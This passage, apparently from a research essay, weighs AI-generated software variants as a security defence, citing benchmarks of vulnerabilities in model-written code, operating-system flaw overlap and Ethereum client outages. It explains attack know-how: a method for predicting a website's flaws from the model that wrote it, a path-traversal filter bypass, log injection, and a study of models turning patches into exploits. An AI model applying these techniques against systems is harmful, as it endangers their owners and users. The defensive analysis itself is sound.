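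These differences may also explain the conflicting advice about mixing programming languages. Almeida and colleagues recommend it, partly because pairs of C++ and Java programs reached a ratio of 44,378 on the 3n+1 problem. Single programs for that problem failed on only one in 20,000 inputs, a rate low enough that the same caution applies. But Nogueira and colleagues found a small benefit from mixing languages, and the circle mistake appeared in all three languages that Ron and colleagues tried.

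None of the teams tested the strongest models available by late 2026. Ron and colleagues sampled only one program for each combination of model and language, and acknowledge that a rerun would change the exact counts. Newer models would presumably fail less often, but it is unclear whether their remaining mistakes would be the same ones.

### Several versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary programs used together are more reliable than a single excellent one, even if they share many mistakes. On the evidence then available, voting among ordinary programs improved reliability more than the best development methods improved a single program. Hatton concluded that several versions were worth their cost in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

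According to the argument, voting would also help more as programs improved. That would be true if failures were independent, because halving each program's failure rate would cut the group's rate to about a quarter. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the students' programs, removing the worst one at a time to imitate better programming. The gain from voting among three programs fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen.

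In another experiment, with 20 programs, the gain from voting was 64-fold in a condition where single programs failed about six times in 1,000, but only twofold where they failed about four times in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether better programs will gain more or less from voting.

Hatton compared three teams' salaries with the cost of one excellent team. With language models, extra versions cost little, and the alternative is to use a better model or test one program more thoroughly. The 2026 evidence favors using a better model. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair of models reached 97 percent, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98 percent. In the launch experiment, all eleven Codex programs that passed the screening then handled a million inputs without a failure.

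It is hard to know which model is best for a new job. The researchers could tell because they had tests with known answers, but a defender rewriting a web server has far fewer such tests.

Hatton's comparison also leaves out security. Even the most reliable program creates a monoculture if it runs on every machine. But variants that share few mistakes have to come from several models, some weaker than the best, so the defender may have to accept more flaws in total to keep any one flaw from affecting every machine.

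### What random inputs leave out

Littlewood and colleagues point out that a measured failure rate applies only to the kind of use that the tests imitate. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Voting among three launch programs reduced failures by two-thirds on average, but someone who knows one of the 419 shared inputs can make 38 percent of the single programs and 31 percent of the groups of three fail, so running three programs instead of one gives very little protection against that person.

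The tests also contained only valid inputs. Nogueira and colleagues had an AI agent check that each input followed the rules of its problem, and the 3n+1 tests used whole numbers from 1 to 100. Attackers often send invalid inputs, such as a far too long name or a request that breaks off in the middle. We can't tell from these experiments whether AI-written programs mishandle such inputs in the same way.

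A program can also return the correct output for every input and still be insecure. A web shop's program might return the right invoice to the right customer but leave a copy where anyone can read it, and a test that compares only outputs would miss the flaw.

The number of failures also doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. One student in the 1986 experiment forgot to set the result of a function in one case, so the function returned whatever happened to be in that part of memory. Knight and Leveson counted 607 failures from this mistake in a million inputs. In a server that sends its results to strangers, the same mistake could reveal a password, or the memory addresses that an attacker needs to get past ASLR.

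## Security flaws in AI-written code: how many are new and how many repeat

The failure counts from N-version experiments are of little use for judging security. Two other rates matter to a defender with many variants. The first is how often AI-written code contains a vulnerability, which determines how many vulnerabilities a rewrite removes or adds. The second is how often separately written programs share a vulnerability, which determines how many machines an attacker can reach through each one.

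### Code written from scratch

For *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 380,800 short programs by having 32 models attempt each of 119 tasks 100 times. Every task involves a security decision that the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers tested whether each program worked, then ran it on an attack input. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack test ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every model family, the newest flagship wrote secure, working code more often than the oldest.

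Models are less likely to write secure, working code when the program is longer. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the strongest closed models of October 2026 succeeded in 73 to 75 percent of attempts at the same short tasks, but in only 56 to 59 percent of attempts at complete web backends. On SusVibes, a benchmark made from real projects' security fixes, the frontier models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Across all thirteen models in the comparison, the models that were better at programming also wrote safer code.

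Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing insecure code, reports less encouraging figures. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), it gave 11 new models 80 tasks. The models' average security pass rate was 56 percent, compared with 55 percent in Veracode's first report, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68 percent. According to the company's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), it tested the models without agent tools or security instructions. Only Santos de Moura and colleagues see clear progress, possibly because they follow each model family over time, while Veracode averages over whatever models are on the market.

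Any such average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Veracode reports a pass rate of 83 percent for SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query, but only 12 percent for log injection, which adds false entries to a server's log.

### Rebuilding a program that had a flaw

A defender who makes variants of an existing program wants to know whether its flaws will survive in them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers deleted the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had AI agents rewrite it from a specification that described only what the code should do. Each specification fitted the vulnerable and repaired versions equally well. The researchers then tried to exploit the original flaw in the new program.

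Agents had three tasks for each vulnerability: rewriting the affected functions, rewriting the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Depending on the agent, 74 to 91 percent of the 450 rewrites worked. Claude Fable 5 had the best security result, with 25.1 percent of its rewrites both working and withstanding the attacks. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites, 89.1 percent worked and 24.7 percent both worked and were secure, so about 72 percent of the working ones were vulnerable.

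These rates would be lower for typical code, because the researchers chose only places where people had already made a serious mistake. They also favored vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many lines in large projects.

Some agents had apparently seen the original code in training. Security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the public project from memory, including its vulnerability. For open-source software, hiding the old code from the model doesn't guarantee that the new code will be independent of it.

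Rewriting more code at once improved security slightly. Every agent did at least as well on security when it rebuilt a large part of the project as when it filled in single functions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure, working code rose to nearly a third. The researchers suggest that the code around a missing function makes the agent more likely to restore the original design. This is evidence against localdeity's plan to rewrite a program one function at a time.

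The kind of flaw made a much bigger difference, as the combined results for all six agents show.

| Kind of flaw | Attempts that worked and were secure |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

Agents often checked array bounds without being asked, because careful programmers do that anyway. They almost never worked out which data a server should withhold or which addresses it should refuse to fetch. The second omission allows server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that outsiders can't reach, such as an internal database. Agents missed these rules because they weren't in the specification. A rewrite is therefore least likely to fix a flaw when nobody has written down the rule that the code breaks.

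The agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. Given their individual success rates, about 24 percent of the tasks would have had no secure, working rewrite if failures were independent, but 56 percent had none. For those tasks, deploying code from six different models would not have given a defender a secure, working copy.

At least one agent succeeded on the remaining 44 percent of tasks, and exactly one succeeded on 62 of them. Some of these differences resulted from a single choice. One task involved a Java service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 read the files with a general-purpose loader that lets a file specify which program objects to create, a mistake much like the one behind React2Shell. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

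### Editing and translating old code

An agent that edits a program in place also sees the code around the part it is replacing, and tends to copy mistakes from that code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from real C and C++ projects at 20 places where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked agents to fill the gap. They prepared two copies of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere followed a safe pattern and one in which it followed an unsafe pattern.

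The share of secure implementations was 35.4 percentage points lower on average across five agents when unsafe examples were nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91 percent to 42 percent. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure nearby applications lowered the share of secure, working applications by 3.4 points compared with having none nearby, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

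If a defender has an agent replace a program one module at a time, the agent would see the same old code for every variant, so any bad example in that code could affect them all. Cleaning up the old code first would help, but that would make the original program safer before any variants were made.

Translating a program into another language keeps most of its logic. In *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, Wu, Li and colleagues had six models from 2024 and 2025 translate 199 small programs into Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. An AI reviewer judged 80.3 percent of the originals and 65.0 percent of the translations vulnerable. The programs covered only five tasks, and the reviewer was one of the six models that did the translating.

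Two of the five tasks accounted for most of the improvement. In one, the models replaced a weak random-number generator with a secure one. In the other, moving a number-formatting program out of C removed its memory errors and integer overflows. SQL injection persisted across languages, as one would expect, because it comes from how a program builds its queries.

### What reminders, scanners and reviewers change

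When Wu, Ge and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites that were both secure and working rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. Two other models gained about 16 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The added sentence barely affected whether the code worked. It did little to reduce server-side request forgery and information exposure, where the agent has to guess the owner's policy.

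Reminders also reduced the copying of old flaws. Sun and colleagues still measured gaps of 11 to 32 points between safe and unsafe surrounding code when agents received either a general security reminder or a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points, and a defender might well give that instruction to keep variants easy to maintain.

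Automatic scanners miss many security flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the scanner CodeQL found the flaw under study in 18 percent of AI-written samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74 percent.

AI reviewers do better. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written, they identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time. The agents seldom mentioned the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 11.8 percent of its closing messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking for a separate review is therefore an easy way to catch more flaws.

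*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5 and 78.1 percent of the flaws. In 68 percent of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly, which could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

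Reviewers also share blind spots. Four of the eight models each found about three-quarters of the 265 flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, only about one flaw would have escaped all four, but 23 escaped all eight. Adding reviewers from other companies is therefore worthwhile, but the benefit stops growing much sooner than it would if the models missed flaws independently.

### Guessing hidden flaws from visible features

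If a model makes the same mistakes every time it builds a login page, an attacker may be able to predict a website's flaws without seeing its code. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a tool called the Feature-Security Table to do this. The attacker first has the model generate a collection of websites and scans their code with two security scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. The attacker then links each warning to one of 59 features that a visitor could see, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. The table lists the most likely warnings for each feature.

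A simple count would put the most common warnings on every list, so the researchers scored each warning r for a feature f by

log[P(r given f) / P(r)] − log(1 + 0.8U)

P(r given f) is the warning's share of all warnings for that feature, P(r) is its share of warnings overall, and U is the number of other features for which the table already lists it. Suppose a warning makes up 40 percent of the warnings for login pages and 10 percent of all warnings. The first term is then log 4. If the table already lists the warning for five other features, the second term is log 5, and the score is negative.

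The researchers tested the method on 1,050 programs generated by six models. The main tests covered online shops, internal tools, social media sites, blogs and dashboards. They predicted flaws in each kind of site using a table built only from the other four. In these tests, the table for Claude Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 85.67 percent, the highest of the six.

A success meant that at least one predicted warning matched a warning from the scanner. The researchers didn't attack the sites to measure this, so a success did not mean a break-in. With Semgrep, the table predicted about eight warnings per site, which made one match fairly easy to get. Some of the warnings concerned minor problems, such as error messages that reveal internal details. In a manual check, 74 percent of a sample of Semgrep's findings and 82 percent of CodeQL's were real insecure patterns.

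On new sites of familiar kinds, the table still succeeded 72.5 percent of the time across the six models, compared with 20.3 percent for random lists of the same length. Performance leveled off once the table was built from about 20 generated sites, which would cost around $24 for Claude Opus 4.5 at the study's prices.

The researchers then predicted each site's flaws with a table for the wrong model. Coverage, the share of a site's actual warnings that the table predicted, fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points. This suggests that mixing models helps, because an attacker has to find out which model wrote each variant or accept worse predictions. But the reported ratio between the two results implies that coverage fell from about 62 to 46 percent. A table for the wrong model therefore kept nearly three-quarters of its coverage, because many of its predictions also held for other models.

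### The same kind of flaw and the same exploit

Three popular assistants also made similar mistakes in a much smaller study. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts: one to collect prices from web pages, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort files into folders. They had Claude Code review the nine scripts and merge its findings into 17 classes of flaw. Nine classes appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two.

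The review method limits what one can conclude. Kahn and Hastings told Claude Code to list at most five flaws per script, and it produced 45 findings, the maximum of five for each. Nobody confirmed them by hand. Some of the flaw classes, such as missing timeouts and unused code, may be of little use to an attacker.

The overlap is also not much larger than chance would produce. The three assistants' scripts contained 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 classes. If each assistant's classes had been picked at random, about 7.6 would have been common to all three, compared with the nine in the study. The scripts themselves are stronger evidence of repetition. Every file-sorting script let its settings file send documents outside the intended folders, and every email script put unchecked data into the template. The task seems to have influenced the kind of mistake more than the choice of assistant did.

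However, two programs with the same class of flaw may require different exploits, because an exploit relies on a particular mistake. Suppose two servers both let visitors read files outside the download folder. One accepts a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder". The other deletes "../" wherever it appears but checks only once, so the attacker has to write "....//", which turns into "../" after the deletion. An attacker who has an exploit for the first server can adapt it to the second in minutes.

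Buffer overflows in two programs may be in different functions, be triggered by different inputs and overwrite different parts of memory. An attacker who learns that both programs contain an overflow knows what to look for, but the second exploit could take nearly as much work as the first.

Many other flaws can be exploited without adapting the attack, because every variant of a service has to accept the same requests. For example, one request for another customer's invoice works on every web shop variant that skips the ownership check. Log injection is similar. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly every model in every family wrote code that copied a visitor's message into the log without removing line breaks. An attacker can forge a log entry in any of those programs by putting a line break in the message.

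The attacks in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also went through the program's external interface, so they measure exploit reuse better than a count of flaw classes does. The measure is imperfect because a rewrite counted as insecure if any of several attacks worked, so two insecure rewrites may have been vulnerable to different attacks.

Changing the language or library can keep programs from sharing a flaw when changing the model doesn't. In tasks that involved checking a signed login token, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 percent of the Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to name the signing method, and the insecure programs in other languages accepted more methods than they should have. When programs loaded data from untrusted files, 80 percent of the Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript programs,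 whose loader was safe by default. Each comparison is based on very few tasks, but the cause of each difference is clear. No choice of language helped with log injection.

### Moving out of C and C++

Translating a program into another language can also remove a whole class of flaws from every copy, whether or not the copies differ. In the translation study, moving programs out of C generally reduced vulnerabilities, while moving them into C often added some. Translating into Rust, which checks memory use without slowing programs much, usually improved security, although several models made the database task less secure.

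The best-known field data come from Google's Android. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and Google reported in November 2025 that the share had dropped below 20 percent. Google estimated that Android's Rust code had about one-thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code.

Google reduced memory-safety flaws in Android mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. Old code tends to become safer because people keep finding and fixing its flaws while adding few new ones. A complete AI rewrite would discard those years of repairs. It could still have fewer memory-safety flaws than the old code, but its permission checks and other logic would be new and untested. The Android figures don't show whether such a rewrite would be safer overall, because they don't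 cover old programs translated entirely by AI.

A careless translation from C to Rust can also lose the benefit. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", and a model that translates the C code line by line may put much of the program in those sections.

PHP is written in C, and a successful rewrite in a memory-safe language would probably have blocked the October 2026 attackers' route to running commands on every server. It would not have prevented a logic flaw such as React2Shell.

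### One safer version or many

Producing more variants with the same model doesn't lower the average number of vulnerable machines, but making each rewrite more secure does. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the benchmark's difficult flaws, each working rewrite would have about a 72 percent chance of remaining open to an attack on the original flaw, whether the defender deployed one variant or fifty. The one-sentence security reminder lowered that rate to about 47 percent with little extra effort.

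Spreading the six agents' rewrites over a defender's machines would protect fewer machines on average than using Claude Fable 5's rewrite everywhere, though it would make it less likely that every machine is vulnerable at once. Only about 21 percent of the machines, on average, would get a rewrite that was secure and worked, while the best agent alone solved 25 percent of the benchmark's tasks. The six agents together solved 44 percent, but the researchers needed attacks to test which rewrites were secure. A defender with the same tests would install a secure rewrite on every machine instead of mixing them.

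The cost of review also favors a single version. If a careful security review costs $2,000, reviewing 26 variants once each costs $52,000. For the same money, the defender could have different models and people review one version 26 times. The 23 flaws that all eight AI reviewers missed suggest that later reviews would find less and less. Once further reviews find little, another variant may be worth more than another review, provided it doesn't contain the same hidden flaw.

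This suggests starting with three steps that protect every machine: rewriting old C and C++ programs in a memory-safe language, writing down who is allowed to do what, and having several models review the code. Variants are worth adding afterward, though more for a service that has to keep running than for machines that all hold the same secret.

A defender can also generate several versions and deploy only one. In the archive example, someone comparing the three programs could have noticed that two used the safe loader and rejected the one that didn't. This makes use of differences in how the models write code, and the defender doesn't have to maintain every version.

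## What deployed systems show

Maintaining several variants of a program is more worthwhile if separately written programs rarely share vulnerabilities in real use. Organizations have run different operating systems side by side for decades, and public databases record which flaws affected which systems. People wrote nearly all of this software, so these records are only limited evidence of how often AI-written variants would share vulnerabilities.

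### Flaws that operating systems share

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, compared 11 server operating systems to learn whether a service that runs on several different systems could survive an attack that breaks into one. They took 2,270 flaws reported between 1994 and 2011 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which lists the products each flaw affects, and counted how many flaws each pair of systems shared.

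The table gives six of the 55 pairs. The second column of figures leaves out flaws in bundled applications, such as games and text editors, which a dedicated server doesn't need. The last column also leaves out flaws that an attacker can't use over a network.

| Pair | All shared flaws | Without applications | Without applications, remote only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
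| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Closely related systems reuse each other's code and share many flaws, while unrelated systems share very few. Excluding both application flaws and local flaws cut the number of shared flaws by 76 percent on average and raised the number of pairs with no shared flaws from 9 to 18.

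Stripping down a server reduces the number of flaws two systems share, but it also reduces each system's own total. Red Hat had 66 of Debian's 213 flaws (31 percent), and 13 of the 28 left in the last column (46 percent). For OpenBSD and FreeBSD, the share rises from 37 to 53 percent. Attackers therefore have fewer flaws to find, but a flaw they do find in one of these systems is more likely to exist in its relative as well.

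Only seven remotely exploitable flaws affected four or more systems. Three of them gave an attacker control of the machine, and these affected only the BSD systems, Solaris and, in one case, Debian. Another three were in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, and each affected both BSD and Windows systems. They let an attacker knock machines offline but not take them over. One of these TCP flaws affected six systems, probably because the developers all implemented the same protocol and handled the same awkward case badly.

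Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past overlap predicts future overlap. Using flaws from 2000 to 2009, they picked groups of four systems with few flaws in common, then counted the flaws each group shared over the next two years. The groups shared two flaws when fully installed and none when stripped down. The stripped-down result is weak evidence because three of the four systems in each group had no more than ten flaws between them in those two years.

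The database also has gaps. NVD may list a flaw under two systems when nobody has confirmed it in both, which would make diversity look less useful than it is. It can also omit a system that has the flaw, which would have the opposite effect.

### One kernel in three systems

Garcia and colleagues were surprised at how few flaws most Linux systems shared, and thought this was because each distributor customizes the kernel, the core of the operating system. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues suspected that the earlier count had missed some shared flaws (*From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, 2019). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the Linux kernel as a separate product, so a search for Red Hat's flaws may not return flaws in the kernel that Red Hat uses.

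Gorbenko and colleagues included the kernel entries when they counted the flaws disclosed in six server systems from 2012 to 2017. Windows shared none with the other five. But Ubuntu and Novell's SUSE Linux shared 330 flaws, about 80 percent of the total for Novell's system. The Linux kernel accounted for 301 of the shared flaws. Using products from two different companies can therefore provide much less diversity than one might expect.

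A service could run on Ubuntu, Novell and Red Hat at once and compare the three answers. For each purpose, the table counts the flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network.

| Setup | Stop the service | Falsify its answers | Steal its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu alone | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| Red Hat alone | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell alone | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| All three together | 24 | 99 | 577 |

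An attacker needs a flaw shared by all three systems to stop the combined service, and a flaw shared by two to falsify its answers, because two systems can outvote the third. A flaw in any one system is enough to steal data. In real vulnerability records, the combination had 83 percent fewer flaws that could stop the service than Novell alone had, but nearly six times as many that could leak its data. This is consistent with the profit model's distinction between keeping a service running and keeping a secret.

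Using older releases of the same system is an easy way to get variants, but studies disagree on how many flaws the releases share. Garcia and colleagues found no shared flaws listed for 85 percent of the pairs they formed from Debian and Red Hat releases. Gorbenko and colleagues found extensive overlap in other systems. Of the 63 flaws reported in macOS 10.13, 62 were also in version 10.8, which was five years older, and Windows Server 2016 shared about three-quarters of its flaws with Windows Server 2012. Gaps in the NVD vulnerability database may explain part of the disagreement, since Garcia and colleagues warn that it sometimes omits obsolete releases that have a flaw.

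### Ethereum's separate clients

Ethereum, a network of computers that maintain a shared ledger of transactions, is closer to a natural experiment. Several teams have each written their own program, called a client, from the same public specification, and operators choose which one to run. Computers called validators take turns proposing blocks of new transactions and vote on each other's blocks. A block becomes final, meaning practically impossible to reverse, once validators holding two-thirds of the staked money have voted for it.

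On 4 December 2025, nearly all the computers running a client called Prysm became too overloaded to do their work on time. According to *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, some computers that had probably fallen behind the network sent votes that referred to an old block. To check each vote, Prysm reconstructed an earlier state of the ledger, which takes a lot of computing. Some machines attempted this more than 700 times at once.

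Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 chances to add a block, and voting participation fell as low as 75 percent. Prysm's share of the network was therefore probably about a fifth to a quarter. Validators lost about 382 ether, Ethereum's currency, in voting rewards because of the failure. Blocks also took much longer to reach other computers, according to *Post Fusaka issues summary*. But the other clients kept proposing blocks and voting, and ordinary users noticed little. People running Prysm could recover by restarting it with a setting it already had.

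If Prysm had run on more than a third of the network, blocks would have temporarily stopped becoming final. Offchain Labs also warns that a faulty client with more than two-thirds of the network could make an invalid version of the ledger final. That would take a bug that made the client accept false transactions. Prysm's bug only made it slow, so a larger share would have meant a longer interruption.

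By 12 December, another client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56 percent of the network. Offchain Labs lists this as a result of the Prysm failure, presumably because operators switched. A similar bug in Lighthouse would then have stopped blocks from becoming final. Operators who abandon a failed variant can bring the population closer to a monoculture.

Separately written Ethereum clients gave less protection in May 2023, when Prysm and another client, Teku, both struggled to process votes for old blocks. Prysm ran on about 33 percent of the network, but participation fell further than its failure alone would explain, to 40 percent on the first day and 31 percent on the second. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second. The two teams had made much the same choice to do heavy computation on votes that hardly mattered.

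Lighthouse ignored those votes and stayed up. Offchain Labs considers this the better choice in the circumstances, but says it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing versions of the ledger. Nobody could have known in advance which design would do better, and that is a good reason to have both.

Lighthouse also helped cause the problem, because it sends votes of this kind when a program it depends on stops responding. The votes were valid under Ethereum's rules, but Prysm couldn't handle many at once. Variants that exchange messages can therefore break each other, and testing each variant alone may miss this. The 2025 bug had already been on Ethereum's test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered it.

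Both failures seem to have been accidents, but an attacker could have sent such votes on purpose. A deliberate flood like the one in 2023 would have overloaded two clients with one kind of message.

Ethereum is also less diverse than its list of clients suggests. Before the December failure, specialized outside builders assembled about 90 percent of blocks, according to *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*. When too many blocks went missing, the clients automatically stopped using these builders and assembled blocks themselves. This fallback prevented a second shared service from making the failure worse.

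Five days later, one of the builders failed on its own. BuilderNet (2025) used code from a client called Reth that was missing a necessary update, and it produced invalid blocks for nearly an hour. Other computers on the network checked the blocks and rejected them, so the mistake didn't spread. BuilderNet got only three blocks accepted in that time.

### Is AI making real code more alike?

Separate teams wrote Ethereum's clients, but many programmers now use the same few language models. If this makes their code more alike, existing diversity could shrink without anyone intending it.

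Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, looked for homogenization in 25 Java projects and 25 Python projects, all with signs that coding agents had worked on them. They compared the code each project had in 2021, before ChatGPT, with the functions added by 2024 and those added between 2024 and 2026. For each function, they found the 20 closest matches in the same project and scored the similarity of each pair with one measure of how the code is written and two AI-based measures of what it does.

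In Java, similarity fell after 2021 on the first measure and on one of the other two. In Python, no measure changed significantly. Neither language showed a significant change between 2024 and 2026, when agents came into use. So these projects give no clear sign that AI makes code more uniform.

The fall in similarity in Java doesn't show that AI makes code more varied either. The 2021 collections had about 20,000 functions per project on average, and the later ones about 2,000. A function is more likely to have close matches in a larger collection, so similarity could have fallen even if programmers' habits had stayed the same. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also had no comparison group of projects that avoided AI.

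This study didn't measure similarity between projects, which matters more for security than similarity within a project. If a thousand web shops ask the same model for a login page, all thousand pages could contain the same mistake, even if the functions within each shop's program are as varied as ever.

Similar code can have different flaws. The study includes two functions from a project called doccano that delete items a user has selected. They scored 0.8 out of 1 for similarity, both in how the code is written and in what it does. But only one of them limits deletion to items that belong to the user. Leaving out that limit may be safe in doccano if users are supposed to share those items. In a web shop, it could let one customer delete another's orders.

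*Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) proposes a more direct measure, the number of flaws two products share divided by the total number of flaws. If the total means all the distinct flaws in either product, Garcia and colleagues' counts give 34 percent for Windows 2000 and Windows 2003, 11 percent for Debian and Red Hat, and 0.3 percent for OpenBSD and Windows 2003. Researchers would have to find enough flaws in AI-written variants before they could calculate the same figure for them.

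Marchezan and colleagues ran a security scanner on the 50 projects and found no significant change in the number of vulnerability warnings per function. They also cite Cynthia and colleagues (2026), who studied bug fixes written by agents in Python projects and found that whether a project accepted a fix wasn't a reliable sign that the resulting code was good enough. A defender shouldn't assume that a variant is sound just because it passed ordinary review.

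### What a rewrite leaves in common

Programs can differ in their own code and still depend on the same software. The websites exposed to the React2Shell flaw did different jobs and had different developers, but all used React Server Components. A thousand AI-written versions of one such website would all have had the flaw if they had kept using React Server Components.

Two variants of a web service may run on the same operating system, use the same encryption library and store their data with the same cloud company. Their users use the same few browsers. An attacker who steals the password for the cloud account can reach both variants without finding a flaw in either.

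In the 11 systems Garcia and colleagues studied, bundled applications accounted for about 43 percent of the flaws, and the kernel, drivers and basic system software accounted for the other 57 percent. If a model had rewritten every one of those applications, the 57 percent would have remained. These figures are only a rough guide, and the proportion on a real server could be quite different, because NVD lists many applications as separate products.

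Language models might add to the overlap by choosing the same popular packages for every variant, though there is little evidence for this. Marchezan and colleagues raise the possibility that models favor widely used languages, libraries and design patterns, citing Twist and colleagues (2025), but they didn't measure it themselves. Such a preference would fit the DivAlgo results, in which models tended to use algorithms already popular with people.

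A defender can check fairly easily whether variants share packages, because most projects list the packages they use. If 26 variants all list the same image library, assigning different established libraries to different variants is probably better than telling the models to write their own image code, which would lose years of fixes to the library. The defender would first need to check whether those libraries share code, as Ubuntu and Novell share a kernel.

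### Differences besides the code

Deployed systems differ in more than their code, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in security. During the Ethereum upgrade that preceded the Prysm failure, one operator's copy of Lighthouse malfunctioned for more than six hours. *[Post Mortem] Solstice Incident* (2025) traces this to an automatic update that didn't restart the program properly, so an old version kept running. Simply counting failures per client would have attributed the operator's mistake to Lighthouse.

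Operating systems also get fixes at different speeds. Gorbenko and colleagues estimated that in 2017 the average delay between a flaw's public disclosure and its repair ranged from 34 days for Ubuntu to 225 days for macOS. A system with few flaws might therefore be exposed for longer than one with many. Researchers study popular software more closely, so a rarely used system may appear to share few flaws with others only because they have examined it less.

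OpenBSD and Windows share few vulnerabilities because different people developed them separately for decades. Two rewrites by one model don't have that separate history, and in laboratory tests models often repeated the same security mistakes. The operating system figures may therefore understate the overlap between AI-written variants.

A controlled trial could settle more of this. A company could assign AI-written variants at random to otherwise identical machines, update them all on the same schedule, and pay skilled attackers to break in. The attackers would then try each successful exploit unchanged on every other variant and, where it failed, record how long they took to adapt it.

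## What it costs attackers to adapt

Running many variants makes an attack unprofitable only if adapting the exploit to each one costs enough. AI makes adapting exploits cheaper, just as it makes writing variants cheaper. In the profit model, an attacker breaks even at k = 1 + (gN − D)/a variants, where gN is the total value of the machines, D is the cost of the first exploit and a is the cost of each adaptation. If the defender pays c to produce and check each variant, reaching that number costs

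ck = c + (c/a)(gN − D)

The defender's total cost therefore depends mostly on the ratio of c to a. If AI cuts both to a tenth, the defender needs about ten times as many variants and spends almost the same amount.

Attackers have an advantage because their work is easier to check. A simple program can tell whether an exploit has taken over a test machine, but there is no such simple test for a software variant. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a similar imbalance in security generally. Chismon warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

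### From a security patch to an exploit

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured the current cost of one part of an attacker's work. They gave the company's models security patches and asked for exploits of the flaws the patches fixed. Such exploits work on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Owners used to have some time to install it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

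The first test used 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the models received the source code change and working copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, found a way to crash the old copy but not the repaired one for 14 of the flaws. It then turned eight of those crashes into working exploits. To count as working, an exploit had to read a secret file that JavaScript can't normally reach. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two exploits.

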